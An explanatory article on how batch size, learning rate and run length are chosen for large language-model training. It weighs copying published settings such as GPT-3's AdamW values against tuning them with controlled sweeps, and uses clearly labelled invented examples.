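# Rules of thumb for batch size, learning rate and run length in large-model training, and how well they have been tested

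## What batch size, learning rate and run length do, and how a rule about them can be tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training means running the network on data, measuring how wrong its outputs are and adjusting every weight slightly, many thousands of times over. Before training starts, someone must choose how much data goes into each adjustment (the batch size), how far each adjustment moves the weights (the learning rate) and how long training lasts (the run length). These settings are called hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the weights, which the model learns.

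A bad choice of batch size, learning rate or run length wastes compute or leaves the model worse than it could have been, and a large run costs too much to repeat until the settings are right. So most people use rules of thumb, which are recommended values or conversions that they have not tested in their own setting. Whether such a rule works has to be tested by experiment, which is difficult because the three settings are linked by the arithmetic of training.

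### One training step

The loss measures how wrong the model is. For a language model, it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, so lower is better. Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights together, and $L(\theta)$ is the loss averaged over all the data. The gradient $G = \nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A small enough move against the gradient lowers the loss.

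Computing the true gradient would take a pass over the whole data distribution for every step, so training uses an estimate from a batch of $B$ examples:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla L_{x_i}(\theta)$$

The gradient estimated from a batch is correct on average, but any single estimate has some error. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the estimate's covariance as $\Sigma/B$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradients from single examples and $B$ is the batch size. Quadrupling the batch size therefore cuts the variance to a quarter and halves the typical error. This formula assumes that examples are drawn independently. If a batch is drawn without replacement from a dataset of $n$ examples, the factor $1/B$ becomes $1/B - 1/n$, which is nearly the same when the batch is a tiny part of the dataset. The paper also derives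 that a less noisy gradient supports a longer step, up to a limit. This is one reason why the best learning rate can depend on the batch size, and why there is a critical batch size beyond which extra data per step helps little.

The optimizer is the formula that turns the gradient into a change of the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts the result:

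$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

SGD with momentum keeps a running sum $u$ of past gradients and moves along that:

$$u_{t+1} = \gamma u_t + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_{t+1}$$

With momentum, each gradient also contributes to later steps. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, add up those contributions and get an effective learning rate of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the momentum. At the common value $\gamma = 0.9$, this is ten times the nominal rate $\eta$, so the same $\eta$ gives a different effective learning rate when the momentum changes.

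Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

Both start at zero and so come out too small early on. Adam corrects for this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$, and then updates the weights:

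$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Because of the division, multiplying every gradient by 100 changes almost nothing, and $\eta$ is roughly the furthest any one weight can move in a step. Learning rates for SGD and Adam are therefore on different scales, and a value for one is useless for the other.

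Most language models train with AdamW, a variant from Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. It adds weight decay, a slight shrinking of all weights at every step, and keeps it separate from the gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

This is the form in common use. In the original paper, the base learning rate does not multiply the decay term. In PyTorch, the most widely used training library, it does, and each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ (*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, 2026). At $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a step removes 0.003% of each weight. Doubling the learning rate in PyTorch while changing no other setting also doubles the decay per step, so even a simple comparison of learning rates varies both the learning rate and the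 decay.

### Run length and schedule

People state run length either in steps or in training tokens. If $B$ is the batch size in tokens (for language models, the number of text sequences times their length), $S$ the number of steps and $D$ the total number of tokens, the token budget, then

$$D = B \times S$$

A run on 100 billion tokens takes 100,000 steps at one million tokens per batch and 50,000 steps at two million. Changing the batch size therefore also changes either the amount of data or the number of steps. To compare models of different sizes, people often divide the number of training tokens, $D$, by the number of parameters to get tokens per parameter.

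The learning rate usually changes during a run according to a schedule, and when people quote a single value they mean the peak. Most schedules begin with warmup, a climb from near zero to the peak, to keep training stable. According to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), training becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds a threshold set by the curvature of the loss, and that threshold moves during training. After warmup, a cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, and a linear schedule lowers it in a straight line. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it at the end. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) used this schedule in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, with 2,000 steps of warmup and a decay over the final 20% of tokens.

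A warmup counted in steps brings the entanglement back, because it uses more tokens when batches are larger. With 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per batch, 2,000 warmup steps use 8.4 billion tokens, more than an entire 6-billion-token run. Ajroldi and colleagues had to leave out every combination in which warmup would have taken more than 30% of the tokens.

### Three kinds of rule

The simplest kind of rule is a fixed value, such as a learning rate of 0.0003. Kingma and Ba proposed $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ as good defaults, but only for "the tested machine learning problems", which were small by present standards and included logistic regression on handwritten digits and film reviews. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a weight decay of 0.1 as typical for language models. Using a fixed value assumes either that the optimum is the same across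 settings or that missing it does little harm. A test has to measure the optimum in several settings to see whether it changes.

A conversion is a rule for carrying a tuned value from one setting to another, such as doubling the learning rate when the batch size doubles. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for Adam's $\beta_2$. It fixes the number of tokens it takes for a gradient's weight in the running average to halve, so changing the batch size from $B$ to $B^*$ changes $\beta_2$ to $\beta_2^{B^*/B}$. When the batch size falls from 512 sequences to one, a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 becomes about 0.9999. A converted value can be poor simply because the starting value was poor, so a fair test starts from a tuned value and compares the converted one with the optimum at the new setting. Fitted laws, which give the best value as a function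 of model size and token budget, are more elaborate conversions with constants estimated from many runs.

Finally, a copied recipe is a full set of hyperparameters taken from a published model. Anyone who copies one assumes that the combination will also work in the new training run. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested a widely copied recipe in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Several papers on new optimizers had trained their AdamW baseline, a model of about 100 million parameters, with settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Changing only the learning rate made that baseline reach the same loss up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as many of the new optimizers were claimed to deliver.

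### What a controlled test needs

The basic tool is a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in the hyperparameters under study. Sweeping the batch size with a fixed learning rate can give an unfair comparison, because a learning rate that suits one batch size may not suit another. Retuning avoids this by searching again for the best values of the other hyperparameters at each batch size, then comparing the best results. Shallue and colleagues retuned the learning rate, momentum and (where they used one) the decay schedule, with 100 trials at each batch size in most experiments. Google's advice for new machine-learning projects is similar. It lists the optimizer's settings and the regularization settings (those that discourage memorizing the training data) as the ones that interact most strongly with batch size.

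Papers still often vary batch size without retuning the learning rate. *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of Romanian language models, compares seven batch sizes from 4 to 256 examples at one learning rate and 256,000 training examples, so the smallest batch gets 64,000 updates and the largest 1,000. The paper notes that the resulting curve describes pairs of batch size and learning rate. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) interprets its sweep less carefully. It holds the learning rate at its predicted best value, varies the batch size around its own predicted best, and finds that performance peaks in the middle. The paper attributes this peak to noisy gradients at smaller batch sizes and too few updates at larger ones. Both explanations are plausible, but a learning rate chosen to suit the middle batch size would also produce a peak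 there, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Retuning one setting at a time can miss a better combination. Wen and colleagues changed a single hyperparameter, kept the new value if the loss fell by more than 0.003, moved on to the next, and repeated the round until nothing improved. This keeps the number of runs manageable, but there may still be a better point that requires changing two settings at once. Loshchilov and Hutter found this with SGD and the older form of weight decay. The good settings of learning rate and decay lay along a diagonal, and from some points on it, changing either one alone made results worse while changing both improved them. A joint grid avoids the problem but takes more runs. Ajroldi and colleagues trained at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each pair of model size and token budget.

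Because tokens equal batch size times steps, a comparison of batch sizes also needs a stated budget. Shallue and colleagues found that larger batches, which train on more data, did better with a fixed number of steps, and that smaller batches, which make more updates, did better with a fixed amount of data. This partly explains why papers on batch size disagree. A third option is to fix a target loss and count the steps or tokens needed to reach it. The right choice depends on whether time is scarce or data and compute are. Under any of these budgets, batch sizes should be compared at the end of the run, after the learning rate has decayed. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross during the decay, sometimes more than once, so a ranking from halfway through was wrong.

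The search range has to be wide enough that values on both sides of the best one do worse. If the best value is the highest one tried, the true optimum may lie beyond it. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) reports that the learning rate selected at its smaller budget, 0.016, was at the upper edge of the grid. Shallue and colleagues repeated the search with a new range whenever the best trial fell near an edge. Choosing the range can still be difficult, because in their experiments with transformers (the architecture behind current language models) the fastest settings were typically right next to settings at which training diverged.

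No rule predicts the optimum exactly, so a test also needs a standard for how large an error matters. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) handles this well. It tests its own learning-rate and batch-size rules against sweeps, fitting a parabola to each sweep to locate the optimum between grid points. It accepts any value whose loss is within 0.25% of the best, a tolerance of about a tenth of the main effect it set out to measure.

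At a loss of 3, a tolerance of 0.25% is 0.0075, and differences of that size can arise by chance. A run's random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing the seed slightly changes the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this variation for a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.008 over five runs. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.012. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that its own earlier comparisons had in effect assumed zero noise.

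Noise between seeds depends on the training settings. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained 111-million-parameter models with five seeds per setting and found very little variation, except at the highest learning rates with a constant schedule, where the loss sometimes spiked and did not recover. The number of repeats a test needs depends on how large the gap is relative to the noise. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026), four seeds were plenty. The architectures differed by 0.40 to 1.05 in perplexity (the exponential of the loss), the largest standard deviation across seeds was 0.08, and the difference had the same sign in every comparison of runs with the same seed. Gaps between neighbouring learning rates are often much smaller.

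### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to know whether a batch size of 250,000 or one million tokens gives the better model after training on 10 billion tokens. The losses below are made up.

| Learning rate | Loss, 250,000 tokens per batch (40,000 steps) | Loss, 1 million tokens per batch (10,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.99 | 3.12 |
| 0.001 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| 0.002 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
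| 0.004 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| 0.008 | 3.21 | 3.03 |

The team has a learning rate of 0.004 from an earlier project with large batches and runs both batch sizes at that value. The large batch wins, 2.98 to 3.06, and the team concludes that small batches hurt. If the team had tuned the learning rate for each batch size, it would have compared 2.95 for the small batch with 2.98 for the large one and concluded the opposite. Using 0.001 for both would have given the right winner but a gap of 0.10, more than three times the real gap of 0.03. A sweep that stopped at 0.002 would have bracketed the optimum for the small batch only, and would have shown the small batch ahead by 0.05.

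With a seed noise of 0.008 per run, the retuned gap of 0.03 is about two and a half standard deviations of the difference between two single runs. This suggests that the gap is real, and a few more seeds at the two best settings would confirm or rule it out. The result would apply to training on 10 billion tokens. If both batch sizes were instead trained for 10,000 steps, the small one would train on only 2.5 billion tokens and would very probably do worse.

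Marek and colleagues describe a real reversal of this sort. An earlier study had tuned the learning rate at every batch size but kept Adam's $\beta_2$ at 0.95, and it found that batches of 16 and 32 sequences did worse than batches of 128 and 256. When Marek and colleagues repeated the experiment and converted $\beta_2$ by their rule, the small batches did as well as the large ones.

So retuning the learning rate may not be enough, and retuning everything usually takes too much compute. Wen and colleagues considered a hyperparameter safe to fix if one value stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss at every model size and token budget in their first round of sweeps. For AdamW, $\beta_2$ met this criterion, but learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size did not. However, their tuned batches held at least 400,000 tokens, while Marek and colleagues tested batches as small as a single 512-token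 sequence, so a list like this is reliable only within the range where it has been checked.

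## The case for starting from published settings

Anyone about to train a language model can usually find a report on a similar one that lists its batch size, learning rate and schedule. Copying those settings takes no compute. It is also fairly safe, since at least one run finished with them, while an untried learning rate may be high enough to ruin a run. The copied values don't have to be exactly right if the loss changes little across a wide range. On this view, a sweep mostly yields an improvement too small to notice, and the compute would be more useful in a longer run or in tests of the training data.

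Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and trains some of its own, argues for starting from published settings in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to how it trained its three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. It points out that the teams behind well-known models started from setups that already worked. Alibaba's first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, Llama 3 from Llama 2, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3. Teams reuse hyperparameters in the same way. Earlier teams had already found and fixed the problems in these setups, and a team that starts from scratch has to find them all again. A team that trains an unmodified baseline on good data will probably get a decent model, and Hugging Face says many successful projects do this.

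Testing, by contrast, takes a lot of compute. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face made more than 100 test runs, which took 115,200 GPU-hours, or about 42% of the 276,480 that the main run took. Few teams have that much compute to spare. Those runs covered architecture and data as well as hyperparameters, so a learning-rate sweep alone would have taken far less.

### Where the familiar numbers came from

*Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* (Bengio, 2012) gives two defaults, a batch size of 32 examples and a learning rate of 0.01. It bases the batch size on computing speed. Above about 10 examples, the hardware can process a batch as one matrix multiplication, which often doubled the speed in practice. Larger batches also mean fewer updates for the same computation, so an intermediate size should work best. However, the chapter's discussion of batch size includes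 no experiment showing that this size is 32, and the balance between speed and number of updates depends on the hardware of the time.

The default of 0.01 applied to standard multilayer networks trained with plain SGD, on inputs scaled to a small range. Bengio thought "it would be foolish to rely exclusively on this default value". He recommended tuning the learning rate if there was time to tune only one hyperparameter, with the aim of getting within a factor of two of the best value. The best rate usually lies within a factor of two of the largest rate that does not make training diverge, so one can start with a high rate and divide it by three until training no longer diverges. Bengio warned that the chapter's recommendations "very often have not been formally validated" and that research groups disagreed about them.

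The best-known learning rate for Adam has even less evidence behind it. On 24 November 2016 Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, tweeted, "3e-4 is the best learning rate for Adam, hands down." (3e-4 is 0.0003.) The tweet, which is on Karpathy's *fave tweets wall*, doesn't specify a model or dataset and includes no comparison.

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Karpathy says he likes to use Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003 "in the early stages of setting baselines", because Adam tolerates a badly chosen learning rate. He says well-tuned SGD almost always does slightly better for image networks, but its range of good learning rates is narrower and depends more on the problem. His evidence is personal experience, and most of his examples are image classifiers. He also tells beginners to copy the simplest well-performing architecture from the most closely related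 paper.

Karpathy makes an exception for learning-rate decay. Code written for ImageNet, a large image dataset, typically cuts the rate to a tenth after 30 epochs (passes through the data). On a dataset of another size, 30 epochs is a different number of steps, so the copied schedule may drive the rate towards zero before the model has converged. Karpathy therefore keeps the rate constant and tunes the decay last.

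*Deep Learning Tips & Tricks*, a practitioner's collection revised in March 2026, still gives 0.0003 as a good default learning rate for Adam and AdamW at a "reasonable model size", adding that smaller models can take higher rates. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) offers a rough check for language models. It lists base learning rates in the style of GPT-3, from 0.0008 for a model with 50 million parameters down to 0.00012 for one with 6.7 billion. The default is near the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale and within a factor of 2.7 of every rate in it. If a learning rate can be off by that much and still work well, and if the GPT-3 rates are themselves good, the default does little harm at any of these sizes.

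### The settings handed down from GPT-3

Most of the settings people now copy for language models match those in the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI set $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and weight decay to 0.1, and clipped gradients at 1.0, shrinking any gradient whose overall length exceeded 1. In the appendix, OpenAI explained the weight decay as "a small amount of regularization" and cited no comparison of values.

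Two years later Meta trained its OPT models, of up to 175 billion parameters, with hyperparameters that "largely follow" GPT-3's. *OPT* (2022) cites transparency and a lower risk of instability as the reasons. Hugging Face found the same AdamW settings in Llama 1, 2 and 3 and in three generations of DeepSeek models, and used them for SmolLM3. Its one change was to remove weight decay from the embedding layers (which turn tokens into vectors), as the OLMo 2 team had done. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that this made training more stable and did not hurt performance in tests of the same architecture on 100 billion tokens.

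By 2026, papers no longer needed to cite a source for these values. *Nothing from Something* (2026), which studies whether a language model can discover the number zero, lists them as "standard parameters" and explains that training was not the project's main focus. That is a sensible reason to copy them, since a poor choice of weight decay would matter little to the study's question.

The evidence on whether the inherited values are good is mixed, though mostly favourable. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay for AdamW was about 0.1, the inherited value. For Lion, a newer optimizer, it was about 0.6, so the value does not carry over even between similar optimizers. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, AdamW did better with a weight decay of 0.5 than with 0.1 at every run length except the longest, where 0.1 was best. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues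 (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that the best weight decay for a fixed model and dataset rises in proportion to the batch size, so 0.1 cannot be best at both half a million and four million tokens per batch.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) found that Adam can train faster with a smaller $\beta_2$ when batches are large, and advised either tuning it or setting it well below the original default of 0.999. They also saw cases where the best $\beta_2$ was much smaller than $\beta_1$, the reverse of the usual order. GPT-3's $\beta_2$ of 0.95 fits the advice to go below the default. Google advises anyone with fewer than 10 trials to tune only the learning rate, and anyone with 10 to 25 to tune $\beta_1$ as well. So copying the betas and tuning the learning rate looks reasonable, at least with large batches. Weight decay is more likely to need retuning when the batch size or run length differs much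 from the published run.

Warmup has its own inherited number, 2,000 steps. It appears in six of eight models whose settings Hugging Face collected:

| Model | Parameters | Peak learning rate | Warmup steps | Batch size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 7 billion | 0.00042 | 2,000 | 9.4 million |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 67 billion | 0.00032 | 2,000 | 18.9 million |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 0.00024 | 2,000 | 9.4 to 37.7 million |
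| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 0.00022 | 2,000 | 12.6 to 62.9 million |
| MiniMax-01 | 456 billion | 0.0002 | 500 | 16 to 128 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 0.0002 | 500 | 67 million |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 0.0003 | 2,000 | 4.2 million |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 0.0002 | 2,000 | 2.3 million |

The same 2,000 warmup steps cover about 4.7 billion tokens for SmolLM3 and 38 billion for the larger DeepSeek LLM. The first OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens, according to *OLMo* (2024). These differences probably matter little in long runs, and Hugging Face found that adding warmup steps generally did not affect performance. For very short runs, Hugging Face says the common practice is to warm up for 1–5% of all steps. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses 2,000 warmup steps in runs of only 7,850 steps, so its models don't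 reach the peak learning rate until they have trained on about a quarter of their data.

The peak learning rates in the table differ by a factor of only about two, while the models range from three billion to a trillion parameters. (Kimi K2 used a different optimizer, so its rate is not strictly comparable.) This agreement is much weaker evidence of a good range than eight independent searches would be, because Hugging Face itself says these teams borrow from one another. Batch sizes agree far less, with the largest more than 50 times the smallest.

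### Hugging Face's own tests

Besides drawing on precedent, Hugging Face trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens at four learning rates. At 0.05, the loss shot up almost immediately and never recovered. At 0.0001, training was stable but much slower than at 0.0005 and 0.005, which gave comparable results despite the tenfold difference between them.

The two equal results could mean that the good range is very wide, or they could lie on opposite sides of a dip, and four points are too few to tell. If the loss follows a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate, its lowest point is halfway between the two on that scale, near 0.0016. Both would then have a loss above the minimum by about a fifth of the difference in loss between 0.0001 and 0.0005. The parabola is only an assumption, and it must fail somewhere before 0.05, where training diverges. One more run at 0.0016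 would have largely settled the question.

To choose a learning rate for SmolLM3, Hugging Face trained three-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. A rate of 0.0002 did much better than 0.0001, and 0.0003 did slightly better again. Hugging Face chose 0.0002, judging that the small gain from 0.0003 was not worth a higher risk of instability in a run about 110 times longer. That seems a fair decision, but the sweep did not locate the optimum, because the best rate was the highest one tried. The sweep also shows that the range of good rates can end abruptly. Halving the chosen rate made the results clearly worse, which is evidence against the idea that any roughly right rate will do.

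Batch size mattered less. Values from two to four million tokens had minimal effect on the loss or on benchmark scores, and Hugging Face picked 2.36 million because it ran fastest on its hardware. This supports choosing batch size for speed within a factor of two, but it doesn't show what happens at half a million tokens or at 16 million.

For larger changes of batch size, Hugging Face suggests multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ when the batch grows by a factor of $k$. It calls this a useful rule of thumb for AdamW, though it derives the rule for plain SGD and warns that Adam's betas can change the behaviour considerably. Over the range of batch sizes in the SmolLM3 test, the rule would change the learning rate by at most 41%, which is too little to show whether the rule is right.

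The choice of schedule also seems to make little difference to the final result. Hugging Face compared cosine decay with two warmup-stable-decay schedules, which lowered the learning rate over the last 10% and the last 20% of training. All three ended at similar performance. The cosine run was ahead for most of training, and the others caught up only once their decay began. Hugging Face chose the 10% version for SmolLM3 because it lets a team extend a run without starting over.

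### How far a broad optimum justifies copying

The more systematic evidence that a wide range of settings works well comes from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. For DeepSeek LLM, its 2024 model family, the lab trained small models at several compute budgets and tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size at each. It counted a combination as near-optimal if the loss was within 0.25% of the best. Hugging Face reports that performance at a given model size and compute budget stayed stable across a wide range of these combinations.

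A loss gap of 0.25% is small, about what changing the random seed can produce. If loss falls with compute to the power −0.05, a plausible exponent for language models, about 5% more compute would close the gap. For SmolLM3's main run, that is some 14,000 GPU-hours, an eighth of what all its test runs took. A team already within 0.25% of the best loss should not use more compute than that to search for better settings.

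The best learning rate also seems to change slowly with scale. DeepSeek fitted a law to its sweeps in which the best rate falls with compute to the power −0.125, so compute has to grow 256-fold before the rate halves. A rate copied from a model trained with ten times the compute would be only 25% too low. If the law is right, the compute used for the two models only has to match roughly.

This is the strongest argument for copying, but it depends on the copied values falling inside the good range, and a range measured on one model may not hold for another. The clearest counterexample is the GPT-3 recipe that Wen and colleagues tested, where the copied learning rate wasted up to half the compute, far more than 5%. DeepSeek's sweeps are also limited in scale. Hugging Face describes budgets of up to about $2 \times 10^{19}$ floating-point operations, while SmolLM3 took about $2 \times 10^{23}$,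 ten thousand times as many. We can only guess whether the range is equally wide at that scale, and checking would take several full-size runs.

DeepSeek varied learning rate and batch size together and found a wide range of good pairs, which does not mean that any good learning rate works with any good batch size. A team that copies a learning rate and then enlarges the batch to suit its hardware may end up outside that range, even though each value looks normal by itself. Hugging Face also says that a team can often raise the batch size for speed without wasting data, but has to retune the learning rate when it does.

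### What a published value leaves out

Hugging Face supports using proven baselines but also gives the main objection to copying them. Published values suit the data, architecture and constraints of the team that chose them, and those constraints may have had nothing to do with performance. The team may have picked the learning rate early in development and never revisited it. Readers cannot tell from a table of settings whether a value was chosen this way or came from a thorough sweep. Hugging Face therefore recommends starting from published values and searching nearby.

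Hugging Face, for example, trained SmolLM3 with a learning rate of 0.0002, even though 0.0003 did slightly better in its tests, because it wanted to be cautious with a planned run of 11 trillion tokens. That reason largely disappears for someone who copies the setting for a run of 100 billion tokens. Hugging Face's playbook explains the choice, but most model reports don't explain theirs.

DeepSeek has published its learning-rate schedules, but not always the reasons for them. DeepSeek LLM held the learning rate constant for 80% of training and then lowered it in two steps, each lasting 10%. The lab published tests of this schedule. DeepSeek-V2 changed the proportions to 60, 30 and 10%. DeepSeek-V3 replaced the first drop with a cosine decay between 67% and 97% of training, followed by a short constant stretch and a final drop. Hugging Face found no tests of either change in the technical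 reports. The new schedules may be better, and DeepSeek may have tested them privately, but the models' success is not evidence that the schedules are better, because so much else changed between generations. Hugging Face advises starting with a simple schedule instead.

Published sources can also disagree, or not cover the model being trained. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32e* (2026) describes both problems for a small GPT-2-style model trained at home, at more than 30 dollars a run. The blogger had taken a learning rate of 0.0004 from a tiny training run in a textbook. When he looked for a better value, he found mostly advice on fine-tuning, and the GPT-2 paper states only that OpenAI tuned the rate by hand. DeepSeek's formula gave 0.0014, three and a half times the textbook value, but for an architecture that differs from GPT-2's in several ways. It also gave a batch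 size of 373 sequences, while the blogger's own rough experiments had pointed to about 97.

Even settings copied faithfully from a published run may need to change during training. Meta adopted GPT-3's settings for OPT partly to avoid instability, but still had to change the learning rate several times mid-run and temporarily lower the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3.

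## The case for tuning in one's own setting

The alternative view is that a team should use published settings only as a starting point and choose its final values from sweeps on its own model and data.

*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known guide to tuning in one's own setting. It was released in January 2023, and Google also hosts it as web pages, which are the source of the Google advice in the first two sections. The five authors, four of them at Google, wrote it because people who get good results from neural networks rarely write down how. "Papers gloss over the process that led to their final results", engineers in industry seldom have time to generalize from their work, and textbooks avoid practical advice. The authors had found only fragments in blog posts, social media and the appendices of papers. They describe their guide as opinion,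 "not any sort of objective truth", and ask readers who disagree to send alternatives with evidence.

Godbole and colleagues advise starting a project by reproducing a published model for a similar problem, but they warn against copying complicated learning-rate schedules. Many of these schedules were made by hand. Someone trained at one rate until progress stalled, then lowered the rate and continued, repeating this until the deadline. The resulting schedule suits that run's other hyperparameters and may not suit other runs. Copying the procedure that produced the schedule would be better, but this is rarely possible when the procedure was a person's judgment.

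### How the method works

Godbole and colleagues start each round of experiments with one question, such as whether a model with more layers does better, and sort the hyperparameters by their role in answering it. A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the team wants to measure, here the number of layers. A nuisance hyperparameter must be retuned for each value of the scientific one to make the comparison fair. The learning rate is usually a nuisance hyperparameter because its best value depends on the architecture. A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, which limits the conclusion. If every run uses a batch of 256 examples, for instance, the answer may hold only at that batch size.

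A team with unlimited compute would not need to fix any hyperparameters. When runs are limited, each extra nuisance hyperparameter spreads the search more thinly, and one side of the comparison may win only because its search happened to find better values. The authors therefore fix a hyperparameter when the resulting caveat on their conclusions does less harm than tuning it would. They are reluctant to fix the optimizer's settings, because these interact most with other changes.

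For exploration, the Deep Learning Tuning Playbook recommends quasi-random search, which scatters trials evenly over a chosen range, like a grid with jittered points. Adaptive algorithms use early results to choose later trials and may find a good value sooner, but a few unlucky runs can lead them to neglect part of the range. Evenly scattered trials show more clearly where the good region is, and they can all run at once. The playbook recommends switching to adaptive search at the end, when the aim is to find the best setting and no longer to understand the problem.

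Nobody can say in general how many trials are enough. Google's web page *Quasi-random search* gives the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier, tuned with 100 trials. It simulates smaller searches by resampling from those trials. Results varied much more between searches of six trials than between searches of 20. Even with 20, the gap between an especially lucky search and an unlucky one was probably larger than the variation between random seeds, which was about 0.1 percentage points on an error rate of 23%. Repeating the winning run with new seeds therefore does not measure all of the noise, because a second search might have picked a different winner.

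Before interpreting the results, the team checks that the best trial is not at the edge of the search range, counts the runs that diverged, and looks at the loss curves of the best few runs. It then compares the best result for each value of the scientific hyperparameter.

### A small study, worked through

Suppose a team trains a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens with an inherited weight decay of 0.1, and wants to know whether 0.3 would be better. Weight decay is the scientific hyperparameter. The peak learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because in PyTorch each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. The team also tunes warmup. It fixes the batch size at 500,000 tokens, which gives 6,000 steps, and keeps the betas and the schedule's shape unchanged.

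For each weight decay, the team runs 16 trials with learning rates scattered between 0.00025 and 0.004. The table gives the best loss in each band of learning rates. All the numbers are invented.

| Peak learning rate | Best loss, weight decay 0.1 | Best loss, weight decay 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 to 0.0005 | 3.44 | 3.40 |
| 0.0005 to 0.001 | 3.39 | 3.34 |
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 3.35 | 3.30 |
| 0.002 to 0.004 | 3.32 | 3.31 |
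| 0.004 to 0.008 (added later) | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| 0.008 to 0.016 (added later) | 3.33 | 3.46 |

After the first 32 runs, 0.3 is ahead by 0.02. But the best result for 0.1 is in the highest band, so the range was too narrow for 0.1. The team adds eight trials per side at higher rates, and the lead disappears. It then repeats the best setting on each side with five new seeds and gets average losses of 3.306 for 0.1 and 3.309 for 0.3. With a seed noise of 0.008 per run, the difference of 0.003 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.005, so the team has no reason to change and keeps 0.1.

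The tuning took 58 runs, and its result holds for one batch size and one run length. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best weight decay rises with the batch size, so a team that later quadrupled its batch size would have to repeat the tuning.

### What the authors marked as unknown

Godbole and colleagues put a robot emoji (🤖) next to advice on which they would like to see more research. They write that they noticed how many neglected questions there were only when they tried to write the guide. Three of the marked passages concern the optimizer, batch size and run length:

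- Optimizer: no optimizer is best for every problem, and even comparing two of them is hard. The authors recommend popular, well-established ones.
- Batch size: the batch size that minimizes training time depends on the dataset, model and optimizer. Nobody knows how to calculate it, so people have to find it by experiment for every new problem.
- Run length: after tuning on short runs, use the extra steps of the long run to train for longer at a high learning rate. With a linear schedule, this means keeping the decay as long as before and extending the constant stretch in front of it. The authors label this speculation.

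Other marks concern gradient clipping and how to tell whether a search has sampled enough points. The authors didn't mark everything they were unsure about. For instance, they call the best type of schedule an open problem but put no robot next to it.

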